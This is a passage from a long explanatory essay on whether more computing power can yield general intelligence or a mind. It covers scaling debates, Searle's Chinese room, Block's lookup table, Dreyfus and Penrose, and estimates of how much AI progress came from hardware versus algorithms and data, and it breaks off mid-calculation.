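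Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who worked on early virtual reality, complained in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by the website Edge, of a reverse Moore's law, in which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster. Indexing all the files on his laptop had once taken an hour. Ten years later, on a much faster laptop, it took all night.

Part of Lanier's explanation is that when a problem doubles in size, the work often more than doubles. Suppose a program compares every file with every other. With 100 times as many files, it makes about 10,000 times as many comparisons, so it takes about 100 times as long even on a processor 100 times as fast. Different parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the slowest holds up the rest. In his case, disks had grown faster than the connections to them.

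He also blamed brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so programmers spend much of their time keeping old pieces compatible with new ones. This applies much less to trained models. Developers routinely round a network's parameters to a few bits each and lose only a little accuracy, whereas similar damage to a word processor would stop it working. The mathematical problem remains, though. The standard form of the network design behind most language models compares every word in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

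Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that software would delay human-level AI until after 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that the software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent to a brain built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain would be slow because of a "complexity brake". *Existential risk from AI* quotes their explanation that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They didn't think that copying the brain would avoid this. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their analogy that nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy without knowing how the parts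 work together.

The complexity brake plausibly describes brain research, which has not sped up in step with computer chips. But Allen and Greaves also claimed that nobody could write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Language models are strong evidence against that claim, because they produce fluent prose even though nobody understood that human ability well enough to program it directly.

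The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that processing power would not magically solve every problem. But he doesn't think minds are beyond machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he called Thomas Hobbes's equation of reasoning with reckoning one of the great ideas in human history. He therefore accepts the weak claim but rejects the strong one, at least about reasoning.

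### The present form of the view

The usual claim now is that present AI methods will keep improving but still lack something. Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet, winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, and was later chief scientist at OpenAI, made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies found that they could reliably improve models by adding compute and data without changing the basic method. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and thought the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

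Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, as the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun has pointed out. Evolution may explain that case, because our ancestors needed good eyes and quick movements for millions of years, but it can hardly explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well. Sutskever concluded that people have a better way of learning, and that someone can find out what it is. He also allowed that neurons might do more computing than people think, in which case part of what is missing would be hardware.

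He added that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest computers. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, used more than 64. Patel objected that people only saw how good the transformer was as they tried it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. His company has less money than its largest rivals, so he also has a commercial reason to favour ideas over size. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

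Sceptics disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks a system must learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and then use that knowledge to plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Either could be right, but evidence for one proposal is not evidence for the other, and it is easier to agree that something is missing than to show what it is.

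Many researchers agree with the first part of this view. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field, with a survey of 475 people. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. About 67 per cent of the respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies.

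The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the survey result as doubt about language models, and TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presents it as doubt about more computing power and data. The question was about all current approaches, so the respondents' doubt was wider than the first headline suggests. According to The Decoder, the report also says that existing systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and lack a human sort of memory for past events.

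The survey is decent evidence of what researchers believed in early 2025, but weaker evidence of what scaling can do. Most academics have never had the chance to train a very large model, and people at AI companies have money at stake in the opposite answer. The 76 per cent were also judging only "current" methods, which developers keep changing, so they could be right even if AGI arrived soon.

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence have moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found this in surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers checked it. In the latest large survey it cites, from 2023, the median date for machines that outdo people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The report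 also notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Programs that nobody wrote

The main reply to all this is that people no longer have to write the program. Training finds it for them, and training takes compute. The 7090 could have run a 70-billion-parameter model, at 24 days a word, only if someone had already found the parameters. To find them takes about six operations per parameter for every word or piece of a word in the training text. For a text of 15 trillion pieces, about as much as some models of this size have had, that makes

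6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The 7090 would need about three trillion years, some 200 times the age of the universe. So the program was missing in 1959 partly because no machine was powerful enough.

Universality still holds, but it no longer supports the conclusion that people draw from it, because it is only about running programs. AI developers use extra hardware to find better programs, as well as to run the same ones faster.

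But a powerful computer finds good programs only when it has a good way to search for them. A tiny program with just 100 settings, each either on or off, has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would take 40,000 years to try them all. Developers can train models with billions of parameters because people invented backpropagation, a way to calculate which direction to move each parameter.

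Turing compared the structure of his child machine to an animal's hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will correct it. Backpropagation traces the causes of errors automatically, but only within a network whose general form someone has chosen.

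He also saw why rewards and punishments are a slow way to teach. A pupil taught only this way can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Language models avoid this limit in their first stage of training, where each word they predict is compared with the correct one. But in reinforcement learning, a model may work for a long time and receive a single score at the end. Sutskever similarly complains that reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute for relatively little learning.

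Even a short program may take a great deal of computing to find. The blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) describes the argument of Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, that evolution packed a huge amount of information into genes and brains, and that AI would somehow have to replicate the process. The post bases a pessimistic forecast on a crude estimate of the computing that nature used. If this is right, Deutsch's one great idea could be small and still out of reach without enormous compute. But developers don't have to begin where evolution did, because they can train a model on what people have already written.

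People still make many of the decisions in designing an AI system. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, lists the type of network, its depth and width, the size of each training step, the measure of error and much else, and estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty such choices. He grants that scale has given models remarkably wide abilities, but objects that they can't change their own structure to suit a problem. For example, a transformer can't turn itself into a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, when a task suits one.

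This last objection is not very convincing, because a language model with access to a computer can write a decision tree and run it. Human-made settings also don't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since evolution fixed much of how people learn and people are generally intelligent. Kriuk's list does show that compute has not replaced the designers, because somebody chose the training method, and a training run improves the parameters without changing that method.

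Compute and method are harder to separate than this suggests. A large language model can often do an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples, although none of its parameters change. Training has in effect given it a second way of learning, which its designers did not write. If this keeps improving as models grow, compute may supply some of the method that Sutskever thinks is missing. But someone will have to devise another way of learning if this one stops well short of what a teenager can do.

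## The view that no amount of computation makes a mind

A third group thinks that no program would produce understanding or experience, however fast the machine, because running a program is the wrong kind of process. They disagree with people who think the right program is missing but might still be found.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave an early version of this argument in his *Monadology* of 1714. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until they could walk around inside it as they might in a mill. They would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple, without parts, and so no machine of any size could perceive.

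A visitor shrunk to the size of a molecule in a hot bath would have a problem similar to that of the visitor in Leibniz's mill. He would see molecules moving but nothing warm, although their motion makes the bath warm. So people can see the explanation of something without recognising it. But physicists have a theory that connects the motion of molecules to temperature, and nobody has one that connects moving parts to perception, which is why the mill still troubles people. It should trouble them about brains too, since a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only cells exchanging chemicals. Leibniz accepted this because he thought that no arrangement of matter could perceive. But someone who believes that brains perceive can't use the mill as an argument against computers alone.

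### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave an argument that counts against programs but not against brains. He started from programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers aren't told whether he ate it, but they will answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer because they stored general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

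Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching shapes in one batch to shapes in another. The rules also tell him which characters to hand back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the characters he hands back "answers". In time he becomes so quick at following the rules, and the people outside so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, even though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

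Searle is running the program and doesn't understand Chinese, so running the program can't be enough for understanding, and a computer that runs it has nothing that he lacks. He argued that a program works only on the shapes and order of symbols (syntax), which don't supply their meaning (semantics). He still accepted that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines. He saw no reason why people couldn't build an artificial brain out of neurons, or perhaps out of something else. Whether another chemistry could produce understanding was for him an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

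Critics at Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a larger system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system, with its rule book, stored characters and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

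This answer assumes that a person would know if something in their head understood Chinese, but people have no access to most of what their brains do. English speakers say "a big red box", not "a red big box", by a rule few of them can state. Searle's better answer was that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objected that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things, because at some level of description it processes information. The stomach is a poor comparison because nobody has found a description under which it answers new questions about restaurants.

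Other critics tried to connect the symbols to real hamburgers. In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that symbols alone aren't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Without his knowing it, some of the Chinese characters come from the camera and others move the legs, and he understands no more than before. In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined a man doing this with water pipes, turning valves to stand for nerve cells firing, and found no understanding in the man or the pipes. But the eyes also send a real brain only nerve signals, and no single nerve cell understands Chinese. In both answers, Searle looks for understanding mainly in the man who does the work, where supporters of the systems reply don't expect to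 find it.

### Searle's review of Kurzweil

In April 1999 Searle applied the argument to the growth of computing power when he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for *The New York Review of Books*. Kurzweil expected computers to become more intelligent than people soon, and people to transfer their minds to electronic circuits. For the sake of argument, Searle accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power and what computers would do with it. He still thought more power brought nobody "one bit closer" to a conscious machine, because a faster computer only manipulates meaningless symbols more quickly.

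Searle used Deep Blue as his example. A man who doesn't know chess could sit in a room with a rule book, exchange symbols with people outside, and win games without knowing he was playing chess. For Searle, Deep Blue was doing the same thing, only much faster. Newer methods make no difference to this argument. Kurzweil had pointed to neural networks, and Searle replied, correctly, that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can, which is another instance of universality. Training weakens the objection that nobody knows how to write the program, but Searle's objection applies to every program, including those produced by training.

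Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing simulation with duplication. A perfect computer simulation of the stomach won't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. But some simulations do reproduce the thing itself. A program that imitates a pocket calculator produces sums as good as the calculator's. The comparison with digestion helps Searle only if understanding is more like digesting than like adding, which is what the two sides disagree about.

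Searle holds that a calculator's circuit just changes voltages, and that the changes count as addition only because people interpret them that way. Bishop takes this further in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He argues that, with suitable labels, any physical object, even a cup of tea, goes through the same series of states as a computer running a given program on a given input. So if running the right program made a computer conscious, the tea would be conscious too, which Bishop rejects. The philosopher David Chalmers, one of his critics, says that a system really computes only if it would have gone through other appropriate states given a different input. A computer meets this condition, but the labels on the tea only fit what happened to it on one occasion. This is a good reply to the claim that computation is everywhere, though it doesn't show that computation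 produces experience.

Kurzweil complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had attacked a caricature, and said he had discussed Deep Blue to compare human and machine approaches to chess. His more important reply, quoted in *RE* (Angelica, 2001), a post to a mailing list, was that Searle's argument would show equally well that the human brain understands nothing. Searle's answer is that brains have whatever causal powers produce understanding, as we know from our own case, and that a program can't supply them. But he admitted in the review that we have very little idea how brains do it, and that he couldn't prove that a computer wasn't conscious. Until someone knows which features of the brain produce understanding, nobody can check whether a computer has them.

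### A slow room and a fast one

Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, saw a chasm between the intuitions of traditional philosophers and the new sciences of mind. The Chinese room depends on intuition, and Searle's description makes the work sound manageable. If the man in the room followed the steps of a language model with 70 billion parameters, at one operation a second without sleep, a single word would take him about 4,400 years. To do the work in his head, he would first have to memorise 70 billion numbers. Nobody has experience of such a system, so nobody has much reason to trust a first impression of what it would understand.

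The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in *Scientific American* in 1990 with a parody called the luminous room. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic tests this by waving a magnet in a dark room. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, and the critic concludes that such waves can't be enough for light. The room stays dark because a hand can move a magnet only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. The Churchlands thought the Chinese room might seem empty of understanding for a similar reason.

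Searle replied in the same issue that waves produce light through their physical properties, while formal symbols have no such properties. The parody shows that a slow, weak case can mislead people, but not that computation would turn into understanding at some higher speed. Physicists can calculate which frequencies are visible, but nobody can calculate which speeds of computation, if any, would produce understanding.

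Daniel Dennett gave speed a larger role. He argued in "Fast Thinking" (1987) that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what matters in its surroundings in time to act isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. A driver, for example, has to recognise a red light in time to stop. The speed needed depends on the circumstances, since someone playing chess by post can spend days on a move and still play intelligently. Searle could accept this and imagine a faster man in the room. Dennett's argument is that competence requires speed, so it bears on understanding only if understanding is itself a kind of competence.

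### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse competently without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing and store them in a table. When a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, and a bigger memory could improve the machine's behaviour without adding to its intelligence.

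Nobody could build this machine. A table that covered every 20-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need

10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ entries

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of the sequences are gibberish, but leaving those out doesn't help enough. If only 30 words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences of 20 words, and more than 10²⁹⁵ of 200 words. Block knew that the machine was physically impossible. He needed only a machine that people could coherently imagine, since his target was the idea that intelligence is good behaviour by definition.

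The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), argues that the size of a lookup table matters. A machine that fits into the universe can't store a reply to every possible conversation, so if it converses well, it has to work out most of its replies from something much smaller. Addition shows how this is possible. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries, but a child who knows the sums of single digits and how to carry can work out any of them. The method is short because it uses the way numbers are built from digits. A trillion-bit language model is also too small to work by looking up whole conversations.

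The man in Searle's Chinese room could follow short rules without understanding Chinese, just as he could long ones, and a pocket calculator can carry digits without, presumably, understanding numbers. So compression doesn't prove understanding. But it means that a program that converses well has captured a good deal of structure in what people talk about, and researchers can test how much a given model has captured.

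Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove a related result about time. They consider tasks for which a checker can recognise a right answer, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes certain tests. A machine with unlimited time needs no knowledge to do these. It can try every possible proof until one passes, without ever studying mathematics. An older method organises the search by running all possible programs side by side and giving more time to the shorter ones. If the best program for the job is *n* bits long and takes a time *T*, the search takes at most about

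2ⁿ × *T*

For a program of 100 bits that takes a second to run, this limit could be 40,000 billion billion years. If past experience has already supplied most of the program's parts, so that the machine needs only 20 more bits to specify it, the limit falls to 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. Achille and Soatto show that to find a solution 2⁸⁰ times faster, a machine must have learned at least 80 bits of relevant information from past data. If the time taken doesn't matter, it can get perfect results without learning anything.

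If insight means learned structure that saves time, a machine needs insight only because its computing power is limited. Achille and Soatto therefore warn that models given more compute could solve more problems by exhaustive search and with less insight, like savants. The figures above suggest that real machines are very far from having unlimited time. The theorem also doesn't cover tasks without a reliable checker, which include most conversation. Like Aaronson's argument, it concerns what a machine must have learned to perform well, and leaves open whether the machine's symbols mean anything to it.

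### Skill, relevance and the body

Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would fail at everyday intelligence because it rests on bodily skill and a sense of what is relevant, and nobody could write either down as rules. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, illustrates the difficulty with the word "hot", which can describe temperature or spiciness. A programmer might add a rule that "hot" means spicy when the text is about a peppery dish. But a peppery dish can also be hot from the oven, so the programmer needs a second rule for when to apply the first, a third for when to apply the second, and so on. A driver who has locked the keys in the car also has no fixed list of relevant facts. A wire hanger lying in the street becomes relevant only when the driver thinks of using it to break in.

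Papert's scathing MIT memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) answered an early version of this view. Dreyfus had claimed that a computer would go round in circles if the meaning of each word depended on the meanings of the others. Papert pointed out that the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99 also make each unknown depend on the other, and people solve them easily (100 and 1). He also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the weak ones of the first decade, without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do better. Papert thought that an intelligent system would have to be large, because it would need a great deal of knowledge.

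By 1988 neural networks had come back into fashion, and Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought them more promising than written rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they suggest that a child who plays with liquids and solids for years learns to deal with a vast number of particular cases without any theory of them. A network might learn in the same way. But it would also have to generalise to new cases of the same type, and examples alone don't settle what counts as the same type. People share a sense of what counts. The brothers thought that a network might require human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could be injured, to acquire that sense.

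Language models are a counterexample to part of this argument, since they cope with "hot", as they do with Bar-Hillel's "pen", without bodies or a list of rules for the purpose. However, they learned from text by people who had bodies, so they may have acquired a human sense of relevance from it. Image recognition gives the brothers more support. Bishop cites experiments in which researchers altered a picture too slightly for people to notice, and a network then misclassified it. The same alteration could cause a second network, trained on different pictures, to misclassify it too. Evidently the networks' categories differed from the ones people use.

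Brey doubts that abstract thought needs a body, since people can lose limbs or become paralysed and still reason. He allows that they may have needed a body to learn, as children first use numbers for concrete objects. Language models make even learning through a body look less necessary for competence. The trouble robots have with ordinary physical tasks is now better evidence for Dreyfus's view.

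Dreyfus's argument, however, is mainly about knowledge that people write down as rules. A trained network also follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about heat or hamburgers. If a network in a robot's body acquired human skills, his argument would give no reason to deny that it was intelligent just because it was a computation. The argument therefore supports the weak claim much better than the strong one.

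### Mathematical insight and living tissue

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians can do something that no program can. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. It shows that some true statement about numbers has no proof from those axioms. Penrose claimed that a mathematician can still see that this statement is true, and so can't be following the axioms as a computer would. The standard reply is that such a system can usually prove for itself that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, so the mathematician does better only by knowing that they are consistent. Nobody could be sure of that for axioms complicated enough to describe a human mathematician, and real mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves.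 Papert noted in 1968 that the logical limits on computers apply to people too. For example, no person has a general procedure for deciding which statements of basic logic are valid. Penrose's argument has few defenders among logicians, though Bishop accepts its conclusion.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends a biological version of the strong claim, though it is more about consciousness than competence. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his account, brains constantly predict the signals they receive, including those from inside the body, such as the heartbeat, and use these predictions to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. He thinks emotion and the basic feeling of being a living body come from this regulation. He also doubts that anyone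 could separate a brain's program from its hardware, since the activity of living cells continually changes the cells. Seth doesn't claim to have proved any of this. He treats intelligence and consciousness as different things, so a machine could become very capable without experiencing anything.

Even if feelings evolved to keep bodies alive, it doesn't follow that only living tissue can have them. Kurzweil argues that artificial parts could support them too, and points to devices such as cochlear implants, which already do the work of small parts of the nervous system. If surgeons replaced the brain bit by bit with parts that did the same job, it is hard to see at what point consciousness would disappear. Searle answered that such parts would duplicate the brain's causal powers, so their success wouldn't show that computation alone was enough. Seth's view also suggests that an artificial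 part might have to be alive to do everything a neuron does. Watching the patient couldn't settle the argument, because the patient would behave in the same way whether or not consciousness had disappeared.

### What the strong claim would limit

If Searle is right, computers may still do everything that Kurzweil predicted. His argument assumes a room whose answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it doesn't show that a computer must fail at any particular task. In his review he distinguished two senses of "intelligent". In the first, he is more intelligent than his dog because of what goes on in his mind, and he held that no computer is intelligent in this sense because computers have no mental life. In the second, people can call a chess machine more intelligent than Kasparov because it gets better results. General intelligence is intelligence in the second sense, so Searle's argument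 doesn't limit how much of it a computer could have.

Penrose and Dreyfus do name things that people can do and computers supposedly can't, so new results in mathematics or robotics can count for or against their claims. Bishop combines arguments about consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and concludes that a person working with an AI system will remain more powerful than the system alone. Only the argument about mathematical insight could support this conclusion, because the Chinese room already gives perfect answers, and adding someone who understands them would not improve them.

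How people describe a machine can still matter a great deal. Kurzweil expected people to move their minds to better hardware and to come to accept machines' claims to be conscious. Searle objected that he could already program his own computer to print "I am conscious". If Searle is wrong, people who dismiss such claims may one day mistreat machines that can suffer. But if he is right, someone who replaced their brain with a computer would not survive, even though the machine would talk just as they had.

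## How much of AI's progress came from chips, and whether ideas depend on them

Moravec and Scaruffi both credited faster machines with most of AI's progress, but neither had good measurements of how much came from the machines and how much from better methods. Researchers now have some such measurements, though the results depend heavily on what they count.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, split the recent growth into three yearly factors. The compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over the last decade, spending on hardware grew about 2.5 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, improved about 3 times a year. A developer who buys twice as many chips, each twice as fast, has four times the compute, so the factors multiply:

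1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues call the result growth in "effective compute". They round it down to ten times a year and warn that every factor is uncertain. When factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by their sum.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware per dollar | 1.5 | 0.41 | 17% |
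| More spending | 2.5 | 0.92 | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.10 | 45% |
| Together | 11.25 | 2.42 | 100% |

The table's one-sixth share for better chips covers only a decade of progress, not everything that AI systems can do. Compute per dollar had already been growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year for fifty years before that, which adds up to an increase of about 640 million times. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $500 each. On that trend, the same computing power would have cost some $600 billion half a century earlier, too much for anyone to have trained AlexNet.

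The factors also affect one another. Companies raised their spending because models kept improving, and models improved partly because chips did. If compute per dollar had not improved over the last ten years, developers would have had to spend 58 times as much to get the same compute, and it is hard to believe that investors would have paid for it. Effective compute is also an input, and how much it improves a model's abilities is a separate question.

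### Smaller transistors and other hardware gains

Smaller transistors explain only part of the hardware gains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, concludes in *Trends in machine learning hardware* that better hardware performance played a "modest role" in the last decade's advances, compared with the growth in training compute. Rising investment took developers from a small number of chips to massive supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so about half the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from using more chips.

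Much of the improvement in each chip came from design changes. In a 2023 talk, Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, broke down a thousandfold gain over ten years in how fast a single NVIDIA chip could run AI models. Shorter number formats gave a factor of 16, because a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 32-bit numbers. Instructions that do many multiplications at once gave a factor of 12.5, and skipping some of the zeros in a network doubled the speed. Smaller transistors gave only a factor of 2.5, or 13 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

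This probably understates the contribution of miniaturisation. Over the same period, NVIDIA's largest chips went from about 7 billion transistors to 80 billion. Designers came up with the new circuits, but without smaller transistors they could not have fitted nearly as many of them on one chip. Dally's figures are also for peak speed, which real programs seldom reach.

### How researchers measure better methods

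Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute developers needed in different years to reach the same level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied 230 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of a little under 3 a year.

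Most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models score nearly full marks, so it is hard to compare models over longer periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = S(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then finds the values that best fit 1,324 known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

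They then related capability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the method. To find *k*, they used three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Models within a generation had the same training recipe and differed in compute, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same improvement from compute alone would have to multiply it by

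*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This gives an estimate of 6 times a year, twice the figure in the table, but it rests on only twelve Llama models. The second generation alone gives 4 times a year and the third gives 20, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range is 1 to 50, so the new estimate isn't good evidence that the older one was too low. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

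Estimates of "catch-up" progress are higher still. These measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls once someone has reached it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in December 2025 that it might fall 60-fold a year. Later developers have an advantage because they know the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho and colleagues left such models out because the small model's total doesn't include the compute that went into the larger one.

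Similar estimates of algorithmic progress may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, equivalent to about a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI's figure is for the compute used to train a model, while the price-based estimate reflects what customers pay to run one.

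It is also unclear how much of this progress is algorithmic. Researchers usually apply the term to any improvement that compute does not explain, including gains from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and algorithms by experiment. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using the same compute for each. The 2019 recipe was OpenAI's for GPT-2, and the 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, text collections were far larger, and developers filtered them with classifiers trained to predict which text would help a model.

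With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to having 12 times as much compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to having only 3.7 times as much. Together, the two changes improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times in six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44 times, so they evidently overlap when measured as savings in compute.

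If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, their share in the table would fall from 45 to 25 per cent and the hardware share would rise from 17 to 23. If they improved by a factor of 6 a year, algorithms would have 58 per cent and hardware 13. The true shares could easily lie outside this range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the usual assumptions can change an estimate of software progress almost tenfold.

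Patel and Han think that their low figure is partly due to the size of their models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so it gains more from careful filtering than a large one does. Many improvements in method help little at small scale because they are meant to stop very large training runs from failing. If so, how much a new method saves depends on how much compute the developer has.

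### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had made AI methods more efficient. They began with an estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In one set of experiments, researchers replaced the newer parts of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from older networks to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so measuring inventions one by one and combining the results exaggerates their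 total effect. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold improvement, far short of 22,000-fold.

They then varied the amount of compute. They trained a modern transformer, an older-style transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. The LSTM was the standard network for language before the transformer. It reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each design, the avoidable part of the error falls as a power of the compute *F*:

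avoidable error = *a* × *F*^(−*s*)

The exponent *s* is how fast the design improves with compute. If two designs have the same exponent, the better one saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If the new design has a larger exponent, its advantage grows in proportion to

*F*^(1 − *s*(old) / *s*(new))

If the old exponent is four fifths of the new one, each 100,000-fold increase in compute makes the new design's advantage ten times as large, with no improvement to the design.

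The two transformers had nearly the same exponent, and the LSTM's was clearly smaller. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their extrapolation gives

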